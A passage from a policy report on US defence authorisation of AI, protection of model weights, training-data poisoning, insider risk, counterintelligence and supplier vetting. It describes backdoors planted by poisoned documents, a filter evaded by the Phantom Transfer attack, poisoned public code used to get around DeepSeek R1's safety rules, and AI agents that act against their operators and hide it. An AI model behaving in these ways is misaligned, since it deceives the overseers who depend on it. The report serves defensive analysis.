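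These replies are mostly right, but they support using the framework differently. The official should spend less time on the scores and more on how much damage a successful attack could do, because the agency can control the damage without knowing how likely the attack is. The package should also give a range for each likelihood and list what would change the decision.

### Who bears the loss

The authorising official may not be the person who suffers if the decision is wrong. In the example, many of the reports could come from another agency, whose sources would be in danger if the reports leaked. A hidden backdoor might also go undiscovered until the official has moved to another job.

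US rules partly address this problem. According to Carroll, a military system that handles the most closely held intelligence also needs an authorisation from the intelligence community. This gives the people responsible for protecting the sources a say, but the team must satisfy two sets of officials with different requirements.

Carroll is mainly concerned about the opposite bias, which arises because authorising officials answer for security breaches but not for delays, so asking for more documents is always the safe choice for them. Programme managers answer for delivering on time and within budget, and contractors earn more from visible features than from security. People who use the system every day suffer more often from poor performance than from cyberattacks, but they have no formal role in the decision. A former intelligence officer told Carroll that important software fixes had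 been left waiting for approval, and believed civilians had died because of that software.

That account is one person's recollection and Carroll does not identify the operation, so it cannot show how often delay leads to deaths. But it illustrates how refusing to accept one risk can expose soldiers or civilians to another.

Teams can also look for a lenient official, which Carroll says people in the field call "authorizing official shopping". The Air Force alone has had more than two dozen authorising officials, and no central directory shows who covers what. Some teams shop around only because other officials are too busy to take them on. But a supplier with something to hide could do the same, and a foreign intelligence service might learn which offices are most lenient.

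The Pentagon keeps authorising officials separate from the people who buy systems so that deadlines do not override security. This is a strong argument against simply rewarding those officials for speed. Carroll suggests giving contractors and programme managers security records that follow them to later projects, and paying contractors more if they fix threats quickly. These measures would give contractors and programme managers a stronger reason to care about security while leaving authorising officials independent.

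### Delay and paperwork

Carroll found no government figures on how long authorisation usually takes, either for the whole process or for any single step. The best evidence in the study comes from a cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects, some of which took as long as 36 months. More than half were delayed by problems getting passwords or access to the right websites. Because the sample is small and comes from one firm, it doesn't establish how common such long delays are.

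Carroll argues that much of the time is spent before the formal work begins. A new company first has to find an official with the right authority and enough time, then learn which documents that official expects. Some officials keep blank forms on internal sites that outsiders cannot open. In Carroll's fictional example, which draws on interviews, a programme manager trying to field a swarm of AI drones needs months just to find an official. The example shows why a company with good technology might give up.

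Delays in approval can make a system less secure. An authorising official with only a handful of staff may be responsible for hundreds of systems, and an important security update can wait in the same queue as a new feature. The team then has to either install the update without clear permission or leave a known weakness open, giving any foreign intelligence service that knows about it more time to exploit it.

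The paperwork may reveal little about the real risk. Assessors who understand software, current threats and the mission are rare. Carroll describes assessors who asked for documents about physical hardware when the system ran in a cloud, and warns that AI will widen this skills gap because checking a model's training data takes quite different skills. Officials with no time to look deeper may trust a package because it is complete and in a familiar format, a result Carroll calls "compliance theater".

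Monitoring became a formal requirement in 2014, but Carroll finds that agencies rarely do it continuously, and that many officials look at a system again only when its authorisation expires. If a foreign service corrupted a model update a month after a three-year authorisation, the next full review could be 35 months away.

Some practitioners think the critics blame the framework for problems caused by bad management. In *Defense Industry Welcomes Initial CSRMC Policy*, an article from the military communications association AFCEA, the cybersecurity engineer Magdalena LoGrande said the framework was already moving towards continuous monitoring but lacked enforcement and support from leaders. Michael Smith of the security company DigiCert said leaders always promise the end of checklists. Any system of controls needs evidence that people have applied each control, so new systems tend to include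 a checklist under another name.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding the DoD’s New Cyber Security Risk Management Construct (CSRMC)* also defends NIST's framework, which was meant to work at three levels, with leaders setting the overall tolerance for risk, managers applying it to each mission, and engineers securing individual systems. According to the paper, if leaders and managers do nothing, engineers are left to fix problems one at a time, and new software will not help much.

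Carroll wants to keep approval before use. The Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, had suggested skipping it, but Carroll replies that a fine cannot undo a leak of sensitive data. *Outpaced* proposes that officials publish their most important controls and approve systems that meet them. AI programs would then keep attacking each system to look for weaknesses. An approval by one military or intelligence official would normally count across the armed services, except for systems such as nuclear command.

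Publishing the important controls seems sensible, since a foreign service gains little from knowing that an agency requires encryption. Wider reciprocity is riskier. It would save a lot of repeated work, but if the first official missed a backdoor, every unit that relied on the approval would inherit it. Carroll also acknowledges that AI programs with access to many agencies' security reports would gather those agencies' weaknesses in one place, creating a very attractive target for espionage. He therefore wants a trial on unclassified, low-risk systems first.

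### The Pentagon's newer framework

In September 2025 the Pentagon announced a successor, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, saying the old framework relied too much on static checklists and manual work. Katie Arrington, then the acting chief information officer, had already called authorisations to operate "stupid" and "archaic".

The Construct has five phases: design, build, test, onboard and operations. Teams are supposed to plan security from the start, test the system under stress, and turn on automatic monitoring when they deploy it. The Construct also has ten principles, including automation, reciprocity and attention to the controls that matter most. The biggest change is that authorisation would depend on a constant flow of evidence instead of an inspection every few years.

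Continuous authorisation predates the Construct. An Air Force software unit began using it in 2018, and the Pentagon published criteria for it in 2024. Carroll finds that it has made updates much faster for teams that already had an authorisation, but has not made a first authorisation easier to get.

Continuous monitoring could expose a hidden intruder sooner than a three-year cycle would. But it works best on what computers can easily measure, such as missing updates and unusual logins. A dashboard could show that every server was healthy while a sabotaged model kept omitting facts about the shipyard from its summaries. To catch that, the agency would have to add the results of its own checks on the summaries to the dashboard.

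The Pentagon has been slow to say how the Construct will work. AFCEA reported in late 2025 that the first policy was a two-page outline and a graphic, and that a government shutdown had delayed the implementation plan. CSIAC's *DoW Cybersecurity Policy Chart* (2025), a guide to the rules in force, still listed the old framework's instruction in November.

In March 2026 Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's new chief information officer, told Congress that the department was reviewing its risk management and refining the authorisation process (*Transforming the Department of War's Technology Ecosystem and Cybersecurity Program*, 2026). Her written testimony does not mention the Construct. In a keynote speech, she said an overhaul building on the Construct was under way and urged the department to "assume a level of compromise" (later reported in GovCIO Media & Research, *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO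 Reforms Underway*). Carroll wrote in August that it was too early to judge the results.

The Construct therefore seems to be a plan to change the old framework, and there is little public evidence that the new approach has replaced it. An authorising official still has to decide whether to accept each system's risk, probably using much the same documents as before.

Congress has pushed for speed more directly. Section 1521 of the annual defence policy law for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to set deadlines for authorisations, let teams appeal against delays, and explain delays in writing. It also requires reports to Congress twice a year, which could provide the missing figures on how long approvals take. Carroll sees the section as the first reform to make officials answer for delay. An official facing a deadline may approve a system that needs more testing, so Congress should also ask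 how often approved systems later turn out to have serious weaknesses.

Pressure also comes from the top of the Pentagon. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) describes a January 2026 memorandum from Secretary Pete Hegseth that called for AI adoption at wartime speed and set a 30-day target for "AI Model Parity", meaning that the department should have new commercial models within a month of their release. A team that needs several months to find an authorising official cannot meet that target unless the new model goes into a system that is already authorised. The target therefore makes the lighter review for models in the Tailoring Guide much more important.

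### What Congress ordered for AI security

The same defence law, enacted in December 2025, contains two sections on protecting AI. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for AI that the department acquires. The framework must cover insiders, supply chains, poisoned data, tampering and theft. The department must then write it into the rules for contractors.

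Protection has to be proportionate to the harm to national security or foreign policy that theft of the system or tampering with it would cause. A model that sorts maintenance requests would need much less protection than one that helps choose targets. This requirement resembles the Joint Security Commission's 1994 advice to start with the value of the asset, and Congress applied it to many assets, including model weights, source code, training data and the methods used to build the system.

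The strictest rules are for the most capable AI systems, which are the most likely to interest skilled attackers. At the top level, contractors would have to protect these systems much as the government protects its national security systems, such as those used for intelligence and military command. Congress has therefore put the most capable AI fairly close to the commission's exceptional class of assets, for which cost hardly mattered.

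Congress still requires the Secretary to weigh the benefits of extra security against the harm of slowing the development and use of AI. Suppose a rule would delay a useful model by six months and make theft half as likely. The delay may do more harm than good if theft is a remote possibility to begin with, but it may be worth accepting if a foreign service is actively trying to steal the weights and could use them against American forces. Congress gave no formula for this comparison, so the result will depend heavily on the same uncertain estimates of likelihood that authorising officials use.

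The section applies only to AI that the Pentagon acquires, so it does not cover civilian agencies. It could also exclude a supplier's most powerful unreleased model, even if a thief could use that model to attack the department.

The companion provision, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), covers the department's own practices. In it, the U.S. Congress ordered a department-wide AI security policy within 180 days, by mid-June 2026. The policy must address tampering, data leaks, hidden instructions, model theft and supply chain attacks. Congress also called for a review of current practice by 31 August, including the risks from staff using unauthorised AI and models from foreign countries of concern.

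Section 1513 required a progress report on its framework, also due in mid-June, but set no deadline for finishing the framework. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, explains that the framework is supposed to become part of the Pentagon's certification scheme for contractors. But in July the Pentagon suspended the next phase of that scheme to look for ways to reduce the scheme's burden, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. The Pentagon may therefore have to decide what the scheme will look like before it can add rules for AI.

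The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), a related instruction that took effect on 8 September, is mainly about modernising and reusing software. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that the instruction requires each part of the department to determine the risks of every AI-enabled capability, check before use that it has dealt with them well enough, and monitor performance afterwards. Teams must also record which models and important datasets they used to write or test software, so that they can trace the affected code if one of those models is found to be compromised. These duties are useful but cover only some of what Congress asked for in section 1512.

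Neither the section 1512 policy nor the section 1513 framework appears to have been published by early December 2026. The Pentagon may still have met its deadlines by issuing a policy without publicity or reporting to Congress in private. But suppliers still have no public AI framework showing how well they must protect their model weights for a Pentagon contract, and authorising officials who want AI-specific advice still have the optional guide from July 2025.

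## Security practices that limit theft and tampering

### Zero trust and separate networks

Kirsten Davies urged the Pentagon to assume that some of its systems were already compromised, which is the principle behind zero trust. A zero-trust network checks every request for access, including requests from inside. Older networks had most of their defences at the outer boundary, so an intruder who got past it with one stolen password could often reach most of the machines behind it.

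Suppose a contractor on a zero-trust network asks to open a file of model weights. Software checks the contractor's password and physical security key, whether the laptop belongs to the agency and is up to date, whether the contractor's job requires that file, and whether the request is unusual for the time of day. If all the checks pass, the contractor gets access to that one file for a limited period, and the system records the decision. A thief with only the password would fail, and one who also had the laptop and key could reach only what the contractor can reach.

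These checks do little against someone who misuses access that their job requires, as Klaus Fuchs did. They also depend on the system that verifies identities. After getting into some networks through SolarWinds' software, the Russian officers stole the keys that such a system relied on and forged logins that looked genuine. Converting large, old networks is also slow, and the Pentagon's 2022 strategy allowed until September 2027 to reach even its basic target.

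Separating networks limits how far an intruder can go. If a laboratory keeps its email and model weights on different networks with few connections between them, someone who breaks into an email account still has to do most of the work of reaching the weights. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies advise organisations to manage AI hardware from a separate network with its own logins and records, and to make machines reject unsigned firmware. But one wrong setting can undo the separation, as the configuration error in AISI's simulated network showed.

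The strictest form of separation is a network with no outside connection. Stealing a model from such a network is much harder. But data, models and updates still have to come in, usually on disks, and any of them can carry an attack. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, reached a plant that had no internet connection, probably on a USB drive. Security updates also tend to arrive late on these networks. A company that sells access to a model over the internet cannot disconnect the machines that run it.

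### Five levels of protection for model weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, set out the best-known standard for protecting weights. It describes 38 ways to steal weights and five levels of security, each defined by the strongest attacker a laboratory at that level should usually be able to stop.

| Level | Strongest attacker | Rough size of the attack |
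|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal group or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A routine operation by a leading state hacking service | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

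RAND's researchers advised laboratories to keep all copies of their models' weights on a few closely watched systems, cut the number of people with access, and hire outsiders to try to steal the weights. They thought protecting against the strongest attackers would take years of further investment.

Limiting outgoing network traffic gives a laboratory's security team much longer to notice a theft of model weights, because the files are so large. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. Copying it takes less than half an hour at 10 gigabits a second, but about 18 days at 10 megabits a second. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in 2025. A thief could get around them by carrying out a disk, or shorten the copying time by storing each weight less precisely. The limits also do almost nothing to protect smaller secrets, such as Leon Ding's 2,000 pages,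 which would probably have gone through in minutes.

Encryption protects stored weights, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model, and an intruder who controls that computer can then copy them. Confidential computing prevents this by decrypting the weights only inside a protected area of the chip, which even the machine's administrator cannot read. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank possible improvements to AI security. Confidential computing came fourth in importance, and a tamper-resistant hardware module for holding weights came eighth. Both would shift trust to the chip's designer and manufacturer, and neither would stop a rival from distilling the model through its answers.

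Experts were still listing such measures as priorities two years after RAND's report, which is a bad sign. Gekker and colleagues write that the gap between the adoption of AI and its security is widening, and that laboratories, governments and large companies have yet to adopt systematic protections. Banerjee and Aarne call the implementation of RAND's framework incomplete. Some of the people behind *AI Security Priorities* also work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies and could profit from the advice. They disclose this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to check for bias. All these judgements are general and don't rate individual laboratories, so an agency that wants to know how well its own supplier protects a model still has to ask the supplier and find out who checked the answer.

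The budgets RAND assumed for attackers are also out of date. The $1,000 it assumed for an amateur would now pay for five runs like those in which GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's network. A real laboratory should be harder to break into, and OpenAI's safeguards should hinder an amateur who tried this. But a laboratory that met level 3 in 2024 and has changed nothing since may no longer meet it.

### Checking data and models from outside

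An agency may also receive data or models that someone has already altered. The Australian agency and its partners, including America's National Security Agency (NSA) and Britain's NCSC, last updated their joint guidance on this in March 2026. They advise organisations to put outside data on isolated machines first, scan it for malicious files and signs of poisoning, and move it to the main network only if it passes.

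Isolation works well against malicious programs because it stops them from spreading. Poisoned text is harder to catch because it does nothing until a model learns from it. In one study, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. Someone who read 10,000 randomly chosen documents of similar length from the largest models' training data would have had less than a 2% chance of seeing one of them.

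Automatic filters can check all the training data, but they miss some attacks. Banerjee and Aarne describe an experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model used as a filter failed to remove the poisoned examples even when given an exact description of the attack. In another experiment, a model acquired a backdoor even though neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour appeared in its training data. Both attacks targeted the later stages of training, where most of the data comes from private sources, so an outsider would usually need an insider's help.

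Attackers can reach public training data more easily than private data. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on the text, and users could then get around the model's safety rules. A foreign intelligence service could presumably do more than one person working alone.

The agencies also suggest training several models on different portions of the data and comparing their answers. If only one portion is poisoned, the model trained on it may answer differently from the others. This takes extra computing, so it makes sense mainly for important systems. It fails if every portion includes data from the same poisoned source.

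Safe file formats store only a model's weights and a description of its structure, so they cannot carry a hidden program. The agencies say that these formats rarely have significant drawbacks, so there is little excuse for not using them. Scanning is a poor substitute because malicious model files were still passing the checks on popular sharing sites, according to 2025 research cited by the agencies. Safe formats do not protect against backdoors, however, because those are in the weights themselves.

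A supplier's component list covers the software libraries in its product and, for a model, the sources of its training data and its known limitations. If researchers discover that a library steals data, an agency with good lists can work out within hours which of its systems use it. Without them, the agency would have to ask every supplier, and some would not know. However, a list can include only what the supplier knows and is willing to disclose, and it does not show that the components are safe.

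A register of approved models records exactly which versions the agency has tested. If staff may run only those versions, an attacker cannot simply replace an approved model with a poisoned one. A register works less well for a model the agency uses over the internet, because the supplier can change the model without changing its name. The agency then needs a contract that requires notice of changes, and time to repeat its tests.

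The agencies recommend monitoring a model's inputs and outputs once it is in use. They warn that the agency using the model must also protect the examples it uses for comparison, because poisoned examples would make a poisoned model look normal. Monitoring is most useful against crude or frequent misbehaviour. A backdoor activated only by one rare trigger may produce nothing unusual for years.

The agencies add that removing some of a model's weights, compressing it or training it further can disrupt hidden programs and some forms of poisoning, though this often reduces performance. Given the results in *Sleeper Agents*, relying on further training to remove a backdoor would be unwise. The agencies do not rank their recommendations, and leave each organisation to choose based on its own risks. An agency with little money could reasonably start with cheap measures such as safe formats and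 a register, and reserve the multiple models for systems where a wrong answer could be disastrous.

### Why a valid signature does not clear a model

A poisoned model can pass a signature check just as a poisoned dataset can, as an example shows.

Suppose an attacker adds 250 poisoned documents to a public collection of text, and a developer trains a model on the collection. The model learns a backdoor from the poisoned documents. The developer then calculates the finished model's hash, a short string of characters that would almost certainly be different if even one weight changed, and signs the hash with a secret key. When an agency downloads the model and calculates the hash again, it matches the signed one, because the backdoor was already in the model when the developer signed the hash.

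The agency can tell from the signature that it has exactly the file the developer signed in April. If an intruder had replaced the file on its way to the agency, the two hashes would not have matched. But the backdoor was already in the model when the developer signed it, so the check passes. The same thing happened to SolarWinds' customers, who received updates that had been backdoored before the company signed them.

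Developers can narrow the gap by signing earlier and more often. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signing checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, and verifying them at each stage so that an intruder could not swap in a poisoned model unnoticed. Developers also record how well the model performs at each checkpoint, so crude damage to the weights would show up as a sudden drop in performance. These measures would not detect the 250 documents, because they were in the data before the first checkpoint.

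The agencies describe methods under development that would track every change to a dataset since its creation. These records could expose someone who altered an existing dataset, but they would be less useful against an attacker who wrote poisoned documents and published them openly, because nobody altered those documents afterwards.

For ordinary software, a customer can sometimes rebuild the product from its published components and check that the result is identical. The agencies hope to extend this to AI. To rebuild a leading model, a customer would have to repeat its training, which few agencies could afford, and control every random choice to get the same weights. Even a perfect match would show only that the developer had used the stated data and method, and the stated data could be poisoned.

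### Background checks and limited access

Most of these technical measures depend on the loyalty of the people who run them. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which vets staff for most of the US government, carries out 2.7 million background investigations a year, according to ExecutiveGov. Investigators typically check an applicant's identity, finances, criminal record and foreign contacts. These checks can exclude people with obvious problems, but not someone with a clean record whom a foreign intelligence service recruits years later.

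The government used to reinvestigate cleared staff every five or ten years. It now also uses continuous vetting, in which computers regularly search criminal, financial and other records and alert an investigator to changes. Air University's *Agency Protects DOD Classified Work From Adversaries* reports that DCSA does this for the Defense Department's cleared civilians and contractors, and also checks around 10,000 companies. A large unexplained debt may now come to light in weeks instead of years. A careful spy can still keep their relationship with a foreign intelligence service out of any database, and as in the spy-screening example, most alerts will concern innocent people. Continuous vetting also does not cover the many employees of commercial AI suppliers who have no clearance.

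Limiting access works even when vetting fails. If no one can copy the weights without a colleague's approval, a spy needs an accomplice or a careless colleague. The rule weakens when approvals become routine, and it is weaker still against senior people. Banerjee and Aarne point out that executives can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need, and influence the internal review. An agency should therefore ask whether its supplier's rules apply to the chief executive.

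Controls on files do not prevent people from collecting secrets in other ways. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that in the autumn of 2026 police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of planting a listening device in a company conference room. The Justice Department alleges that the engineer was in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. If the allegations are true, restrictions on the model weights would not have protected what people said in that room.

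An insider programme brings together information that different departments hold separately. The security team may see that an engineer has downloaded far more than usual, while a manager knows that the engineer is angry about a lost promotion. Neither fact means much alone, but together they may justify a conversation. The response can be help with a personal problem as well as an investigation. US agencies must also monitor what users do on classified networks.

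Executives need their own training. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that a spy's approach may begin over drinks or on a dating app and rarely starts with a request for secrets. He said the warning signs include a relationship that moves unusually fast and encouragement to keep it private. By the time a security officer objects, the executive may not want to listen, so O'Neill also wants companies to give other people a way to intervene.

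### What vetting costs

All this makes hiring harder. A clearance can take months, and a good AI researcher with several offers may not wait. *The next counterintelligence threat may be hiding in federal hiring* (Kyzer, 2026) argues that agencies must protect recruitment from exploitation by foreign services without driving away the people they need. A laboratory that rejected everyone with relatives in China would lose many capable researchers, some of whom would go to work for its Chinese competitors.

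The harm to civil liberties is harder to measure. Monitoring that can catch a spy also records the behaviour of every loyal employee, and investigators can mistake ordinary foreign ties for disloyalty. In 2022 the Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage, after several cases against academics collapsed and critics accused it of bias against people of Chinese descent. Feith, who wants much stronger counterintelligence, also told Congress that insider security must protect civil liberties and openness. One way to protect both is to judge people mainly by their conduct, such as hiding a second job, rather than by their nationality.

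In 2022, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began vetting its research partners for foreign ties and met strong resistance. Scott Myers, who leads the programme, recalled that academics called it McCarthyism and that even DARPA's scientists feared a "chilling effect", according to Defense One (2025). Myers said that partners became more receptive once they learned that they could still work with leading foreign researchers, sometimes under special rules. He has an interest in describing the programme as a success, and his account would not include researchers who decided not to apply. Still, designing safeguards around a particular project seems better than a general ban, because it excludes fewer talented researchers and gives fewer people reason to feel accused.

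### AI agents as insiders

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, propose that agencies treat AI agents as possible insiders too. Agents increasingly have access to sensitive files and networks, and in experiments some have acted against their operators' wishes and tried to hide it. Most insider rules were written for people and may not cover agents. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing an agent in realistic conditions before giving it access, monitoring it continuously, and restricting what it can do in case both measures fail. They acknowledge that an agent that behaves badly in an experiment may not do so in use. They go too far in calling the risk "functionally indistinguishable" from the human one. Unlike an employee, an agent can be tested thousands of times and switched off at will, but a flaw in one agent will usually be present in every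 copy. The basic proposal is still sound, and it would also limit the damage from an agent sabotaged by a foreign service.

### Recovering from a breach

The damage from tampering depends partly on how quickly an agency can return to a model it trusts. The simplest preparation is to keep earlier versions of each model, with their test results, going back further than an attack is likely to stay hidden. The SolarWinds intruders went undetected for 15 months. If an intruder had been altering an agency's models for that long and the agency had kept only the past year's monthly copies, every copy would be suspect. Storage is cheap enough to keep several years' worth. An older version may lack recent security fixes, so the agency should test it again before relying on it.

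Recording which version of a model produced each result also helps. In Banerjee and Aarne's imagined attack on a coding model, nobody notices for nine months, and companies can no longer tell safe code from unsafe. An agency with good records could at least find the affected code or intelligence summaries and check the most important first.

Sometimes the supplier is the problem, and the agency needs to switch to another. Changing suppliers in an emergency is difficult because instructions and tools that work well with one model may work badly with another. An agency can prepare by keeping a second supplier's model tested and authorised, and occasionally running real work on it. The second supplier should share as few components with the first as possible. For less important work, the backup could be staff who still know how to do the job without AI.

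The joint guidance tells organisations to write a response plan for their AI supply chain and to require suppliers to report incidents on discovery. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked shared response plans third among improvements for value for money. Rehearsing a plan shows whether it works and can expose problems before a real incident, such as a password known only to someone who is on holiday. In a rehearsal, the agency might learn on a Friday evening that its main model has probably had a backdoor since March. The team then has to find someone authorised to switch the model off, preserve the evidence before wiping any machines, warn everyone who relied on the results, and keep the office running on Monday.

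Recovery from theft is far more limited, because the thief's copy of the model keeps working. A laboratory can still close the route the thief used, replace stolen passwords and warn its customers, who may want to move their most sensitive work to a different model.

### Why companies need outside help

A supplier that considers only its own losses will tend to spend too little on counterintelligence, because much of the harm falls on the government if a foreign service steals a model that an agency relies on. *Economic Espionage*, from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, notes that counterintelligence measures use money that companies could otherwise spend on growth, and that companies lack the resources and expertise to stop foreign services alone.

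The largest AI companies are now spending more on counterintelligence. Ma reports that Anthropic had hired 33 people for this work in 2026 by mid-November, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI had hired 22, up from nine, and Nvidia had hired 16 in the same year as its spy scandal. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. The figures, from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, count hires and do not measure whether security improved.

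At those salaries, Anthropic's 33 new employees would cost between about $7 million and $17 million a year. A leading laboratory can afford that, but the small firm that maintains one component of its software cannot. A former Secret Service agent told Reuters that demand for experienced people exceeds supply. Some come from the intelligence agencies, and OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Such hiring gives the laboratories people who know how foreign services work, but the agencies may lose some of the staff who would have helped other organisations.

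### Cooperation with intelligence agencies

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), enacted in December, orders the NSA's director to write guidance on defending AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states. The NSA must identify weaknesses in advanced AI and the parts of the supply chain that would help an adversary most, and set out ways to detect attacks and recover from them. The director may work with companies and researchers who volunteer, and may provide computing power. The guidance can be public or secret. The section sets no deadline and places no duties on companies, so its effect depends on how useful the guidance is and who is allowed to read it.

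A year later, on 8 December 2026, the NSA said it was working with AI laboratories against foreign spies who were "actively targeting their models, research, and people". Lotz (2026), in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, quotes the agency saying this lets American companies develop their technology securely "at full speed". In its statement, the agency did not explain what the help consists of, so outsiders cannot judge it.

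The NSA was also responding to Reuters reports that the laboratories had paused some cryptography research under pressure from the agency, and that the agency was considering new rules. These rules could require security clearances for sensitive work and give the NSA a first look at major code-breaking discoveries, according to *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (The Straits Times, 2026). *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that the agency denied slowing technology but did not say whether it had asked for a pause.

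There is a good case for keeping a dangerous security weakness from foreign spies until the affected systems are repaired. But the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it might prefer to keep the weakness secret and use it. Companies that expect this may be slower to ask the agency for help.

TechSpot's *The CIA is now briefing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026) reports that the CIA has begun briefing the three companies on China's AI work. It cites a Washington Post report that one current and two former officials confirmed. Knowing what Chinese developers are working on could help a laboratory guess which of its secrets they want most, but a warning that a particular employee or supplier is a target would be more useful. Smaller suppliers do not appear to be included in the briefings.

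Military investigators say they are also helping companies guard against spies. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage* that some executives find the help often one-sided. But AFOSI, the Air Force's investigative service, says in *From the Valley to the Battlefield* that companies trust it because its staff know how to help "without getting in the way". The service is describing its own work, and the executives are better placed to judge whether the help was useful.

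The FBI's cyber chief, Brett Leatherman, has the opposite complaint. He worries that companies report too little and says they misunderstand what the FBI does with their information (Starks, 2026, *FBI cyber chief worries private sector not sharing enough cyber threat information*). Both complaints can be true. A company that reports an intrusion may hear nothing back because the answer is classified or because investigators are protecting a case, as seems to have happened when nobody warned Jensen Huang. It then has less reason to report the next one. The government could encourage reporting by giving security clearances to a few people at each important supplier and telling them promptly what it did with their reports.

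### Proposals for a closer partnership

Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept up with China's efforts to steal technology, according to *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Feith proposes a lasting agreement between the government and the leading laboratories. The government would share classified warnings, help vet staff and investigate suspicious approaches. In return, the laboratories would meet serious standards for access, monitoring and the security of their suppliers.

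Feith is also concerned about smaller companies. A start-up can become important to national security within months, when a prototype suddenly works, and nobody in Washington is responsible for noticing. Feith calls the point at which a company becomes this important the "counterintelligence threshold". Companies that cross it would get a named contact, threat information and voluntary security assessments. Only those with classified information or sensitive contracts would face stricter duties. This would help small suppliers that cannot afford their own specialists, but officials would need clear criteria for choosing them. A list of the chosen companies could also help a foreign intelligence service pick its targets.

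Ashley Deeks and Kristen Eichensehr (2026), in *Ramping Up Corporate Counterintelligence*, want Congress to find out whether other important companies, like Nvidia, are at risk of espionage without knowing it, and to press the executive branch and the companies to improve their defences. Congress can demand documents and testimony that a voluntary partnership might never produce. It could also ask the agencies how many companies they have warned, how long the warnings took, and whether the companies found them useful. The answers would show whether the executives' complaint is justified.

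## Rules for vetting and excluding AI suppliers

A government that cannot make its suppliers secure can still choose between them. An imaginary American company, Larkfield, sells a program that summarises reports. It downloaded an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may copy, from a Chinese developer and fine-tuned it, which means training it further for a particular task. A Luxembourg fund owns 15% of Larkfield and may appoint one of its seven directors. A Chinese state-owned company provided 40% of the fund's money. The Pentagon wants the program for a classified network, and a civilian agency wants it for ordinary office work.

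Separate American rules on Larkfield's owners, staff, model and contract together determine whether the two customers may buy from it. Some of these rules apply to only one of the customers.

### Owners and investors

Larkfield has to pass a test for foreign ownership, control or influence before it can work with classified information. DCSA applies the test under the National Industrial Security Program, the government's rules for companies that do classified work. A company is under foreign ownership, control or influence if a foreign interest has the power to direct the company's decisions in a way that could expose classified information or harm a classified contract. This applies even if the foreign interest has never used that power, and whether the power comes from shares, a loan or a contract.

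The company starts by filling in a form about its foreign shareholders, directors, debts and income. It must declare foreign holdings of 5% or more, including indirect ones. The Chinese company's indirect share of Larkfield is 40% of 15%, or 6%, so Larkfield has to declare it as well as the fund's own stake. Officials then consider three factors, all of which count against Larkfield: how sensitive the work is, whether a foreign government backs the investor, and whether that government has a record of spying on the United States.

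The sale can still go ahead if DCSA and the company agree on ways to limit the investor's power. If the investor cannot appoint a director, a board resolution denying it access to classified information may be enough. If it can appoint one but does not control the company, the company usually enters into a security control agreement. It adds an outside director, who must be a cleared US citizen with no earlier ties to the company or the investor, and sets up a committee of cleared directors and managers to oversee security. An investor that controls the company must accept stricter terms and may have to hand its voting rights to cleared US citizens.

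Larkfield would probably need a security control agreement, unless it could persuade the fund to give up its board seat. With a Chinese state company involved, DCSA might decide that no agreement was good enough. But the option of mitigation is valuable because it gives the Pentagon a way to counter the tactic Drake feared, in which a hostile state buys a small stake in a good supplier so that the Pentagon will drop it.

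These agreements restrict what an investor may do openly, but they would not stop the Chinese company from bribing one of Larkfield's engineers. They also depend on Larkfield knowing who is behind the fund. If the fund hid its backers, Larkfield could honestly declare only a shareholder from Luxembourg. The civilian agency's purchase would not trigger the test, because it involves no classified information.

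### Uncertain new screening duties

An amendment by Senator Joni Ernst to the fiscal 2026 defence bill would require the Pentagon to vet its contractors for links to Chinese intelligence and give it a year to formalise the process, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Joni Ernst Unveils Amendment To Purge CCP From US Defense Industrial Base*.

Jason English's *AI-Enabled Continuous Monitoring* treats the amendment as binding law with a deadline of 30 September 2026. He expects DCSA to validate the screening of suppliers instead of relying on their self-reporting. He also expects the screening to cover political and informal influence as well as ownership, and to continue throughout the contract. These changes would help with a case like Larkfield's, where the worrying connection is two steps away from the company and could change at any time.

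It is unclear how much of this Congress enacted. English cites no section of the law, and his deadline does not match 18 December 2026, one year after enactment. He also works for Babel Street, which sells screening tools, so he has a commercial reason to urge contractors to act early. He reports that the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, promised to publish proposed rules for comment. A supplier should treat English's account as a forecast until it finds the duty in a published rule or in its own contract.

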